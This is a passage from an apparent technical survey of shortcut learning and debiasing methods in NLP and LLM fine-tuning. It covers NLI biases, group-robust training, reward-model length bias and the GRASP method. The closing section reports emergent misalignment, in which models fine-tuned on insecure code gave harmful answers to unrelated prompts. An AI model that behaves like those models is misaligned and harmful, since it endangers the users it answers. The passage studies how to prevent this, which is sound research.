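Suppose the teacher gives the three labels probabilities of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), and the first label is true. If β is 0.8, the formula raises each probability to the power of 0.2, which gives 0.98, 0.55 and 0.55. Rescaling these to sum to one gives targets of about (0.47, 0.26, 0.26). If β is 0.1, the targets are about (0.87, 0.06, 0.06), close to the teacher's probabilities. If β is 1, all three labels get the same probability.

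For any β below 1, flattening keeps the labels in the same order. Accuracy depends only on which label has the highest probability, so the main model can still learn the right answer. In the example, training lowers the true label's probability whenever the main model puts it above 0.47, which limits what the model can gain from the shortcut. Unlike the product of experts, the method doesn't give extra emphasis to bias-conflicting examples. One drawback is that the true label affects the targets only through β, so the main model also learns the teacher's mistakes.

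The next table compares the two methods. Each cell gives the change on the ordinary test and then on the challenge set.

| Bias and test sets | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap (MNLI, HANS) | −1.6, +8.1 | +0.1, +8.0 |
| Hypothesis-only (MNLI, MNLI-hard) | −1.8, +3.0 | −0.5, +1.5 |
| Claim-only (FEVER, balanced FEVER) | −2.5, +3.8 | +0.6, +2.6 |

Confidence regularisation matched product of experts on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI. Most of the gain came from examples testing the subsequence version of the overlap rule, where accuracy rose by almost 14 points. For hypothesis-only bias, confidence regularisation avoided most of the loss seen with product of experts but achieved only half the gain. On a second balanced version of FEVER, it gained 1.8 points, compared with 1.1 for product of experts.

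Training on the teacher's unflattened probabilities raised accuracy on HANS by 3.3 points without using any information about the bias. This is about two fifths of the total gain.

The method also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Expected calibration error, the average gap between the two, fell from 9.0 to 5.4 on MNLI's matched data. The product lowered it to 7.7, and the learned-mixin raised it to 9.9.

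Confidence regularisation works less well when most of the dataset is biased. On QQP, the bias-only model gives the true label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of examples, compared with 12% on MNLI. Many of the flattened targets therefore give the labels nearly equal probabilities, and the main model learns little from them. This may explain why the method loses some accuracy on QQP duplicates.

Adding 2,500 unbiased examples from PAWS to the training data helped. Confidence regularisation then reached 77.1% on the rest of PAWS, compared with 71.6% for ordinary BERT.

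### Does the main model use the same shortcut?

Discounting an example makes most sense if the main model would otherwise solve it with the shortcut. In *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) tested whether it would, using validation examples from MNLI and FEVER that ordinary BERT and a biased model both labelled correctly. The biased model was either TinyBERT or a BERT that saw only the hypothesis or claim.

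The researchers removed one token at a time from each example and recorded how much each model's score for the true label changed. They then measured how similar these changes were between the two models. Two annotators also judged whether the models had used similar evidence in 1,000 examples. The similarity measure agreed well with these judgements, so the researchers used the judgements to choose a cut-off.

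On MNLI, BERT and the biased model used different evidence in 32% of the examples, whichever biased model the researchers used. On FEVER, the share was about a third with the claim-only model and nearly half with TinyBERT. In one MNLI example, the biased model predicted contradiction mostly because of "never" in the hypothesis, while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis.

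In contradictions, BERT mostly relied on the same cues as the biased model. It used different cues more often in entailed pairs, at least on FEVER and with the hypothesis-only model on MNLI. Amirkhani and Pilehvar therefore suggest making the discount depend on the label. They acknowledge that a main model using different evidence may just be using a different bias. The result shows that BERT solves many examples differently from the biased model, but not that it solves them properly.

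Amirkhani and Pilehvar did not retrain a model to see what keeping these examples would gain. With Modarressi, they later did so by mixing the product loss with the ordinary one:

loss = ρ* × product loss + (1 − ρ*) × ordinary loss

ρ* = ρ^p_train(y)

Here ρ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the evidence the two models use, and p_train(y) is the product's probability for the true label. This is the version used for MNLI; the general formula has two more settings.

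In the earlier example where the bias-only model is right, p_train(y) is 0.89, the product loss is 0.12 and the ordinary loss is 0.69. If ρ is 0.9, the mixed loss is 0.17, so the example still contributes little to training. If ρ is 0.2, the mixed loss is 0.56, close to the ordinary loss.

| Training objective | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7% | 62.9% |
| Product of experts | 81.1% | 68.0% |
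| Product plus ordinary loss, fixed mix | 83.3% | 66.6% |
| Product plus ordinary loss, mixed by similarity | 82.8% | 68.1% |

Mixing by similarity recovers almost half of the accuracy the product lost on MNLI and keeps all of its gain on HANS. The fixed mix recovers more on MNLI but loses part of the HANS gain. On FEVER, mixing by similarity raised accuracy on the balanced set by 1.8 points over a fixed mix with the same biased model, but scores varied by about two points between runs. Choosing which biased examples to keep therefore helps a little.

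### Features that the task needs

Sometimes the biased feature itself is part of the task. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish features by two probabilities:

- **Probability of necessity:** in an example that has the feature and the label, the chance that replacing the feature would change the label.
- **Probability of sufficiency:** in an example that lacks the feature and has a different label, the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

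A director's name in a film review is usually neither necessary nor sufficient for determining the sentiment. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" remains positive whoever the director is, so a model can safely ignore the name. Negation in NLI is often necessary but not sufficient for determining the label. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time", and the label can't be determined without knowing whether "not" is there. Word overlap is similar, because replacing a shared word with anything but a synonym usually breaks the entailment.

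To compare the two kinds of feature, Joshi and colleagues added an irrelevant one to MNLI, a pair of exclamation marks that usually appeared with the label "neutral". They then repeatedly removed from RoBERTa's internal representation whatever a linear classifier could use to detect a given feature. Removing information about the exclamation marks had little effect on accuracy. Removing information about word overlap caused a large drop on non-entailed pairs with high overlap, which are the examples debiasing is meant to help. A model has to detect that two sentences share their words before it can check whether the order matters.

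Balancing the data can also leave a model without knowledge it needs, even if it removes a bias. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on high-overlap pairs, with all labels equally common, so overlap did not predict the label. The model still did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailed ones. A high-overlap pair may require knowing that "whole week" means "entire week", while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. A filter that keeps mostly one kind of pair can therefore cause the same problem.

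The same researchers also found that HANS may overstate how much models rely on overlap. RoBERTa-large correctly classified 56.2% of non-entailed HANS pairs, but 93.6% of non-entailed MNLI pairs where the premise contained more than 80% of the hypothesis words. For BERT, the figures were 12.9% and 82.5%. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive, so a model can fail because it hasn't learned the construction. Some of the HANS gains in the cost table may reflect better handling of unfamiliar grammar.

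### Debiased models still encode the bias

A debiased model may still detect a biased feature even when its predictions depend less on that feature. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect a feature from a model's internal representation. For word overlap, the probe classified whether every word of the hypothesis also occurred in the premise.

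Their main measure, compression, is based on the number of bits needed to transmit the probe's labels:

compression = bits needed without the representation / bits needed with it

A compression of 1 means the representation doesn't help, and higher values mean the feature is easier to extract. For overlap in MNLI, compression was 1.9 in BERT before fine-tuning and 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. In the debiased models it ranged from 3.6 to 4.9. The model with the highest compression was also among the best on HANS. It scored 74.0% on non-entailed pairs for the general overlap rule, compared with 38.9% after ordinary training. Increasing γ, which makes the focal loss discount biased examples more steeply, made the bias even easier to extract.

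In six of seven comparisons, models that improved more on the challenge set tended to make the bias easier to extract, but each comparison covered only six to eight models. The exception was negation in MNLI, where the bias became easier to extract even in some models that did not improve on the hard test set. On SNLI, confidence regularisation and one version of the focal loss also departed from the pattern, improving HANS scores while making overlap harder to extract.

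Joshi and colleagues attribute the finding to these features being necessary. A model that handles "not good" correctly has to represent the whole phrase, and a probe can detect "not" from that representation. Their measurements partly support this explanation. The product of experts raised compression for overlap from 3.5 to 4.2. For the irrelevant exclamation marks, balancing the data lowered compression from 47.6 to 10.2, but the product of experts lowered it only to 42.9, and the focal loss raised it slightly.

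Mendelson and Belinkov don't think it is necessarily bad that a bias becomes easier to extract from a debiased model's representation, and this does not in itself reduce accuracy. But a developer who reuses that representation for another task can't assume that the bias is gone.

### Several shortcuts at once

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, argue that removing a weak shortcut can make a model rely more on a strong one. Their evidence comes from image classifiers. Models trained on images whose backgrounds revealed the class did worst on altered test images. Those trained with revealing watermarks did better, and those trained with both shortcuts fell in between, which suggests that the watermarks made them rely less on the more harmful backgrounds. If so, removing only the watermarks would make the models do worse, but the experiment did not remove a shortcut from a model that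 had learned both.

The method trains one model with a penalty on confident errors, then trains a second model of the same design to match the first model's outputs. During the second stage, it masks a random 10–20% of the positions that the second model attends to, so that the model can't depend on just a few of them. It also aligns the remaining attention with the first model's.

On test images with misleading backgrounds and watermarks, accuracy rose from 74.2% to 78.7%. For language, Zhao and colleagues tested only overlap biases, so they did not show that the method weakens several kinds of bias in text. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 61.5% to 70.7%. Its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.2% on matched MNLI and rose by 0.4 points on the mismatched set, though they say that ordinary accuracy did not suffer. On PAWS, accuracy rose by 31 points on non-duplicates and fell by 15 on duplicates.

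*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found a similar trade-off with social stereotypes. It tested four mitigation methods on ten language models, and reducing bias on one dimension, such as gender, often increased it on another, such as religion.

General penalties on a model's weights don't solve this problem either. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies a linear layer that receives known relevant features, relevant features that nobody has identified, and shortcuts. The developer can't tell the last two apart, so penalizing the shortcuts also penalizes useful features.

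This can strengthen a shortcut, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the outcome equals a useful feature *U*, and a shortcut *S* has a correlation of 0.9 with *U* but no effect of its own. Ordinary least squares gives *U* a weight of 1 and *S* a weight of 0. An L2 penalty, which penalises the squares of the weights, tends to spread weight across correlated features. With a penalty strength of 0.1 and both features scaled to unit variance, the weights become about 0.73 for *U* and 0.23 for *S*.

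Hong and colleagues claim to prove that an L2 penalty never increases a shortcut's weight, but this example and their own experiments with artificial data contradict the claim. In those experiments, the standard penalties worked when the shortcut was correlated only with known relevant features, but increased the model's dependence on the shortcut when it was correlated with unidentified relevant features.

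The researchers also built a version of MNLI in which negation appeared in every contradiction in the training data, but in the entailed pairs in the test data. Penalties strong enough to reduce the weight on negation also worsened the model's predictions. In the artificial data, only one method succeeded when the shortcut was correlated with unidentified features. It penalises each feature according to its estimated causal effect on the outcome, which the researchers had set to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else.

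## How much knowledge of the bias the methods still need

Hong and colleagues' successful penalty relied on knowing which feature was the shortcut. Methods for unspecified biases often rely on this knowledge too, because developers use it to choose settings and check results.

A developer who chooses settings by ordinary validation accuracy will tend to pick the ones that remove the least bias. Accuracy on a challenge set is a better guide, but only for a bias that someone already knows about.

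Clark and colleagues had this problem even though they knew the bias in advance. They used the test sets to choose the strength of the learned-mixin's entropy penalty, and they call this an important caveat. They write that a development set with a related but not identical shift would be a plausible alternative, but none of their datasets had one.

Utama and colleagues chose their weak learner without using challenge sets. They tried 20 combinations of sample size and training length and compared the learners' accuracy and confidence on unseen training examples. However, they based the target ranges on their experiment with a planted digit, where they knew the bias exactly. On another dataset, a learner with 60–70% accuracy might have learned mostly legitimate patterns.

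They used classifiers built for overlap and hypothesis-only bias to check what the weak learners had learned on MNLI. They concede in a footnote that this may seem to go against the spirit of not using prior knowledge, but they consider the check necessary. They would discard a weak learner that guesses at random, which a developer can spot from its accuracy alone, but one that has picked up the wrong patterns is harder to spot. Their advice to keep the annealing power at 0.6 or 0.8 also depends on a known bias, because it is based on scores on PAWS.

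Filters raise the same difficulty. A developer has to decide how far AFLite should shrink a dataset, and the predictability scores don't show when it has gone beyond removing shortcuts and begun to remove examples the model needs to learn the task. HANS could help a developer choose, but only for shortcuts based on word overlap.

### Group labels and Group DRO

A group label combines an example's ordinary label with the value of a suspect feature. For negation in MNLI, three labels and the presence or absence of a negation word give six groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any of the six.

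Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used group labels during training. Their method, Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the highest average loss of any group:

loss = max_g (1/n_g) · Σ_{i in g} loss_i

Here n_g is the number of examples in group *g*. The smallest MNLI group, entailed pairs with negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2.0 on this group and 0.1 on every other group. Halving the smallest group's loss lowers the ordinary objective only from 0.114 to 0.107 but lowers the Group DRO objective from 2.0 to 1.0.

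Group DRO barely improved BERT's worst-group test accuracy when training continued until the model fitted the training data. It reached 66.4%, compared with 65.7% for ordinary training. By then the model labelled at least 99% of every group's training examples correctly, so no group had a high loss left to reduce. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 77.7% for Group DRO and 66.0% for ordinary training, while average accuracy was 81.4% and 82.8% respectively. Group DRO therefore needs a suitable stopping point as well as group labels.

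Group labels are easy to produce for negation because a program can search for four words, but for online comments, people may have to mark every demographic identity that a comment mentions.

### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), one of the methods tested on CivilComments, trains a first model for a limited number of epochs, then trains a second model after repeating the examples the first one got wrong several times in the training data. Because the first model's errors determine which examples get extra weight, the method needs no group labels on the training data.

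The developer still needs group labels on a validation set to choose the number of epochs, the number of repeats and other settings by worst-group accuracy. The table compares the method with Group DRO and with Learning from Failure, which trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples that are hard for the biased model. Liu and colleagues tuned every method, including ordinary training, by worst-group validation accuracy.

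| Method | MNLI, average | MNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.4% | 67.9% | 92.6% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 80.8% | 70.2% | 92.5% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 78.6% | 72.6% | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% | 88.9% | 69.9% |

Liu and colleagues report that Just Train Twice closes 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO, on average across two text and two image datasets. On MNLI it closes about half the gap and loses almost four points of average accuracy. On CivilComments it closes nearly all of the gap. However, they note that balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels does about as well as Group DRO on CivilComments, so a large part of the gain there may have little to do with identities. Their version of Group DRO was also at a disadvantage, since it only distinguished comments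 that mention any identity from those that mention none.

The smaller gain on MNLI is consistent with the first model's errors. The worst group was neutral pairs with negation, which make up 1.0% of the training data. The first model got 67% of these pairs wrong, but they were only 2.2% of all its errors. These figures imply that it got about 30% of the training data wrong, so the second model's training mostly repeats examples that are difficult for other reasons.

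Liu and colleagues tested Just Train Twice without group labels in the validation data, but only on images. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the type of bird. In CelebA, the task is to identify blond hair, which is rare among the men. When they tuned the method by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues report about the same accuracy, 60.0% and 41.1%, for ordinary training without tuning on group labels. Nearly all of the method's benefit on these datasets depended on the validation labels.

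The number of labels can be small. On Waterbirds, about 119 labelled images kept worst-group accuracy at 86.9%, though with half as many it fell to 76.0%. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the developer still has to know about the spurious correlation to define the groups.

### Hidden biases and the choice of tuning data

Labels for one bias don't protect a model from others. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared seven methods on images and on questions about images. Five receive bias labels during training, and the other two, including Learning from Failure, do not.

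Each image in the Biased MNIST dataset shows a handwritten digit in a grid. Seven other features, such as the background colour and the shapes in neighbouring cells, each take the value typical of that digit in 70% of training images, but they don't help predict the digit in the test images. When given labels for one feature, Group DRO and two other methods relied less on it but still relied heavily on the other six. Labelling more features made most of the methods less accurate. Group DRO needs a group for each combination of feature values, and seven features with ten values each have ten million combinations, so most groups must be empty.

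Averaged over the runs with one labelled feature, Group DRO scored 27.2%, compared with 42.0% for ordinary training and 56.6% for Learning from Failure. On GQA, a dataset of questions about images, Group DRO scored 46.9% with two broad groups and 19.4% with 133,328 narrow ones. Ordinary training scored 44.8%.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus on methods that don't use bias labels, but their evidence is less clear than this conclusion suggests. One such method, Learning from Failure, did worse than ordinary training on CelebA and only 0.3 points better on GQA. They also tuned all the methods using a validation accuracy that counts every group equally, which requires group labels to calculate.

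To test how much this choice matters, they selected models with a family of measures:

Acc(α) = Σ_g p_g^α · Acc_g / Σ_g p_g^α

Here p_g is the group's share of the data and Acc_g is the model's accuracy on that group. With α = 1, the measure is ordinary accuracy, and with α = 0 every group counts equally. Suppose one group makes up 99% of the data and another 1%. Model A scores 95% on the larger group and 40% on the smaller one, and model B scores 90% and 70%. Model A scores higher overall with α = 1 (94.5% to 89.8%), but model B scores higher with α = 0 (80% to 67.5%).

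On CelebA, Group DRO's accuracy on blond men varied widely with α. Learning from Failure's published setting gave 86% accuracy on this group but low accuracy on the rest, and the researchers could not replicate the original results.

### Choosing a model without group labels

Researchers still commonly use group labels to select models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses them to choose the checkpoint for every method it compares, including those designed to work without group labels. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) finds that inferred group labels for the training data can be quite inaccurate, as long as worst-group validation loss guides the training.

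One alternative is to infer the validation groups too. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses worst-group accuracy on groups that the model itself has assigned to decide when to stop training. On images, this measure's ranking of models matched the ranking by true worst-group accuracy more closely on some datasets than on others. On one dataset where the ranking was less reliable, the chosen model still reached a true worst-group accuracy of 93.7%. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, inferred groups by clustering explanations of an image classifier's decisions, and found that this works poorly with complex features and very small groups.

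Even correct labels may not be enough if a group is small. If a model's true accuracy on a group is 70%, an estimate from 20 examples has a standard error of about ten points, so chance can decide which of two similar models looks better. Delzer and Bender found that having too few such examples made model selection unreliable. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) reports that with little validation data, tuning by overall loss is often safer than tuning by worst-group loss. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) proposes averaging over the three worst groups when selecting a model. On images with many groups, this gave better worst-group test accuracy than selecting by the single worst group. Both remedies reduce noise, but the second still requires someone to define the groups.

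### Why the data can't identify the shortcut

If every contradiction in a dataset contained "not" and no other pair did, a model that compares meanings and a model that only checks for "not" would both separate contradictions from other pairs perfectly. A developer could not use the loss or validation scores from this dataset to choose between them.

Real datasets contain exceptions, but these don't settle the matter either. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with two yes/no features and a yes/no label:

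| First feature matches the label | Second feature matches the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

The data comes in equal parts from two sources, but nobody recorded which example came from which. Two explanations fit the table exactly:

- The first feature is reliable and matches the label 75% of the time in both sources. The second is spurious and matches it 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other.
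- The second feature is reliable and matches the label 85% of the time in both sources. The first is spurious and matches it 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other.

More data of the same kind would only reproduce the table. If the developer knew each example's source, they could see which feature's accuracy changes between sources.

Lin and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that a causal model generates the data, that the reliable features are the direct causes of the label, and that the learner sees inputs and labels but not their sources. They show that for any such dataset with a spurious feature, there is another causal model that produces the same data but in which at least part of the spurious feature is reliable. Crowdsourced NLI data fits their main setting only loosely, because workers received the label before writing the hypothesis, but Lin and colleagues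 say that other causal models could replace the one they assume.

The theorem supports He and colleagues' argument that the training data alone is not enough, but it doesn't show that debiasing without labels must fail.

### Can simplicity or extra information fill the gap?

Weak-learner methods assume that shortcuts are simpler, or that models learn them sooner. Lin and colleagues tested this kind of assumption on two datasets of coloured digits. In one, shape is reliable and colour is spurious, and in the other the roles are reversed. Colour predicts the label better in both training sets, but in the test sets the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

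EIIL, one of the methods tested, uses an ordinarily trained model to guess the sources, then searches for features that are equally reliable in each source. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) does the same search using the true sources.

| Method | Knows the sources | Accuracy, shape reliable | Accuracy, colour reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
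| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL works on the dataset where the feature that an ordinary model prefers is spurious, and fails badly on the one where that feature is reliable. Only IRM does well on both. These datasets are artificial, and the assumption that the preferred feature is spurious has more support in NLI, where weak learners do follow word overlap. But researchers know that overlap is a shortcut because they understand entailment, not because models learn it early.

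How easy a bias is to learn also depends on the model. Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, argue that the assumption that biases are easier to learn may not hold across datasets or networks. Shrestha and colleagues' results on Biased MNIST support this. Their ordinary image network made little use of the digit's position, with accuracy gaps of 2–9 points between images with typical and atypical positions. After they added layers that gave it access to coordinates, the gaps grew to 11–26 points.

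Extra information about the examples can replace the assumption about simplicity. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses details such as the time or place of recording to divide the data into groups. They prove that it finds the reliable features under two main conditions. The reliable features must relate to the label in the same way in every group, however the method divides the data, and each spurious feature's relationship to the label must differ between groups in at least one division. The proof also assumes that the model can fit the data well and that every feature adds some information about the label.

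One test of ZIN used photographs of faces, where the task was to detect smiling and gender was the spurious feature. Worst-case test accuracy was 47.6% with ordinary training. ZIN also scored 47.6% when it could use one other attribute of the face, but 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which received the gender labels, reached 75.0%. With ZIN, the developer still has to judge which attributes satisfy the conditions.

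Genre is an obvious way to divide MNLI, but dividing by genre can't reveal that negation is a shortcut if negation predicts contradiction about equally well in every genre. This may be the case, because workers wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres under nearly the same instructions.

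## Fine-tuning and reward models in large language models

Most of the models in the experiments so far are small by current standards. Developers of large language models usually start with a model pretrained on a huge amount of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset. This smaller dataset can also contain shortcuts.

### Larger models on HANS

In *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on a mixture of tasks that included 10,000 MNLI examples. Llama has about 70 times as many parameters as BERT, but it scored only 69.4% on HANS, compared with about 62% for BERT in most of the earlier experiments. The comparison is loose because those experiments usually trained BERT on all of MNLI.

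The researchers then debiased the training data without naming the biases themselves. An existing method used the fine-tuned model to list suspect features. Llama then rewrote examples until each value of a feature occurred about equally often with every answer:

N(y_i, b_k) ≈ N(y_j, b_k)

Here N is a number of examples, y_i and y_j are any two answers, and b_k is one value of the feature, such as the presence of a negation. Serrano and colleagues sought a similar balance by reweighting, but rewriting also adds new sentences. For example, changing "remembering" to "cannot forget" in a positive film review adds a negation without changing the sentiment.

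| Model and training data | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 84.3% | 69.4% | 86.3% | 62.2% |
| Llama, rewritten | 83.8% | 72.3% | 85.7% | 65.3% |
| Gemma, original | 76.2% | 65.5% | 87.0% | 57.1% |
| Gemma, rewritten | 75.7% | 67.0% | 86.5% | 60.5% |

Rewriting lowered scores by about half a point on each ordinary test and raised them by 1.5 to 3.4 points on the challenge sets. Llama's best HANS score is still far below linguists' accuracy.

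Models that answer from a prompt, without fine-tuning on NLI, can also do badly. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3% on HANS with a few examples in its prompt. A score this close to 50% could come from following the overlap rule or from guessing. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tended to do worse on inferences about metaphors when the two sentences shared less wording, though those sentences also tended to be longer. All the HANS scores here come from models with at most nine billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

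### Planted shortcuts in post-training

Post-training is the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three ways of doing it on data with planted shortcuts:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce good answers.
- **Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)** uses pairs of answers and trains the model to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.
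- **Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO)** also uses preferences, but learns from answers marked individually as good or bad.

Some of the planted patterns add an irrelevant feature, such as a date, to the good answers only. Others restrict the data to a narrow range. For instance, one arithmetic problem asks how many baseball cards a girl keeps, then tells the model to divide the result by 20, which changes the answer from 20 to 1. If every correct answer in training lies between 1 and 5, a model may learn to guess small numbers.

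The researchers trained Llama models of three sizes (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters) on data with nine kinds of planted pattern. They planted each pattern in 10% or 90% of the training data, and produced 162 trained models.

| Task | Examples of planted patterns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Good answers contain a date, or always say "no answer" | SFT often scored 40–48% with planted words or dates, and DPO and KTO 30–34%. Accuracy fell sharply at 90% with "no answer". |
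| Arithmetic | Good solutions contain a certain word, or all answers lie between 1 and 5 | DPO and KTO beat SFT at both ratios. Accuracy was similar or slightly higher at 90%. |
| Instructions with constraints | Sentences end in a special word, or answers use only three words | Accuracy was very low on two of the three patterns. It mostly fell at 90% on the third. |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every case. However, every condition in the experiment includes a planted pattern, so SFT may suit questions about passages better than preference methods do, whether or not the data contains a shortcut. The change in performance between 10% and 90% is a better measure of robustness, and it was often small. The models may not have used the pattern, or 10% may already have been enough for them to learn it.

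### Length bias in reward models

Preferences can also train a separate reward model, which scores answers. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The standard reward model turns the scores of two answers, *A* and *B*, into the probability that a person prefers *A*:

p(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here *r* is the reward. Training raises this probability for the answers that people preferred.

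The best-known shortcut is length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes reward models as often giving high scores to long answers regardless of how helpful they are. It also measures biases towards paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. These biases are easy to specify because a program can count characters or exclamation marks. The language model trains on the reward, so it may learn to write longer answers instead of better ones.

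*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) applied the product of experts to length bias. A preference between two answers is a two-label classification, so the method carries over directly. If *l* is the score from a model of length alone, the product is

p_train(A preferred to B) = sigmoid([r(A) − r(B)] + [l(A) − l(B)])

As with word overlap in NLI, the reward model then learns mostly from examples where the shortcut gives the wrong prediction. Here, those are the pairs in which people preferred the shorter response.

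Length is sometimes good evidence of an answer's quality, just as swear words are sometimes good evidence of toxicity. A longer answer may contain more of what the user asked for, and a reward model trained to ignore length may score such an answer too low.

Reward models can also be corrected after training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a length probe to adjust their rewards. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark that differs from the data used to fit the probe, the adjustment had the opposite of its intended effect on one model, raising the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.369 to 0.441. For another model the correlation rose from 0.267 to 0.305. The paper reports this change as not significant, but the interval it gives for 0.305 ends at 0.298 and so excludes the estimate itself. Both models had already been trained against length bias, so there may have been little left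 to correct. Some correlation is also legitimate if the longer answers are better.

Removing one bias may encourage another, as it did in the toxicity experiments. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias redirects optimisation pressure towards others. A language model that no longer earns more reward for longer responses could still earn it for using bold text.

### GRASP: blocking the largest part of an update

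Methods that aren't given a description of the bias need another way to detect it. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) look for signs of the bias in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' main example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. After fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws, a model also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. This did not happen when the training data presented the same code as educational. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues infer that the first dataset taught the model both to write insecure code and, as a spurious lesson, to write like someone with bad intentions.

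Their method, GRASP, uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components ordered by size. Each component responds to one direction *v* in a layer's input and produces one direction *u* in its output. The steps are:

1. Fine-tune the model as usual with LoRA, a technique that trains a compact update to each weight matrix instead of the whole matrix.
2. Find the largest component of each update and store its directions *u* and *v*.
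3. Discard the updates and fine-tune again from the original model. At every step, remove the part of the gradient *g* that lies along the stored component:

g ← g − (uᵀ g v) · u vᵀ

If *u* and *v* both pointed along the first axis, this would set the top-left entry of the gradient to zero and leave the other entries unchanged. The model keeps whatever it had along this component before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning cannot add to it. Training takes about twice as long because the model is trained twice.

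GRASP depends on three assumptions. The spurious part must push the weights in the same direction in every example. The task must be varied enough to spread over many components. And the spurious part must produce a larger gradient than the task does, which the researchers justify by arguing that the pretrained model finds the unusual combination surprising. Under these assumptions, they prove a lower bound on how well the largest component matches the spurious one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Apart from a term that shrinks as the dataset grows, the bound is

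match ≥ 1 − 2t / (s√r)

where *t* is the size of the average task gradient, *s* is the size of the spurious one and *r* is the number of components over which the task spreads. If *t* is a fifth of *s* and *r* is 25, the match is at least 0.92. If the task gradient is three times as large as the spurious one, the bound is −0.2, which guarantees nothing.

The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with GRASP. The code model had 32 billion parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion. Misalignment is the share of responses to 800 general prompts that were harmful.

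| Training data | Unwanted effect, ordinary | Unwanted effect, GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 59.1% misaligned | 0.0% misaligned | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.5% misaligned | 0.6% misaligned | 2.28 of 5 | 2.28 of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | 47.3% right-leaning answers | 39.7% right-leaning answers | 0.77 of 5 | 0.99 of 5 |

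The result for insecure code is the strongest. Most of the 59.1% were incoherent as well as harmful, and only 4.0% remained after the researchers excluded incoherent responses, but GRASP removed both the coherent and the incoherent harmful responses. A version that found the spurious direction from labelled responses did worse, with 9.8% misaligned after two passes over the data. For medical advice, misaligned responses fell only from about 20 to about 5.

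The task score measures different things across the three tests. In the first two, the tasks are writing insecure code and giving subtly wrong medical advice, so a high score means the model learned the bad behaviour in that domain and kept it there. In the third, the task is giving useful financial advice. The model scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning, and ordinary fine-tuning more than halved that score. The score fell slightly less with GRASP, so the improvement the researchers claim is only relative to a model that ordinary fine-tuning had already damaged.

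They also chose datasets where their assumptions were likely to hold. On other data, the largest component could represent the task itself, so they advise developers to inspect it and judge whether it is worth removing. That judgment requires some of the knowledge the method was meant to replace.

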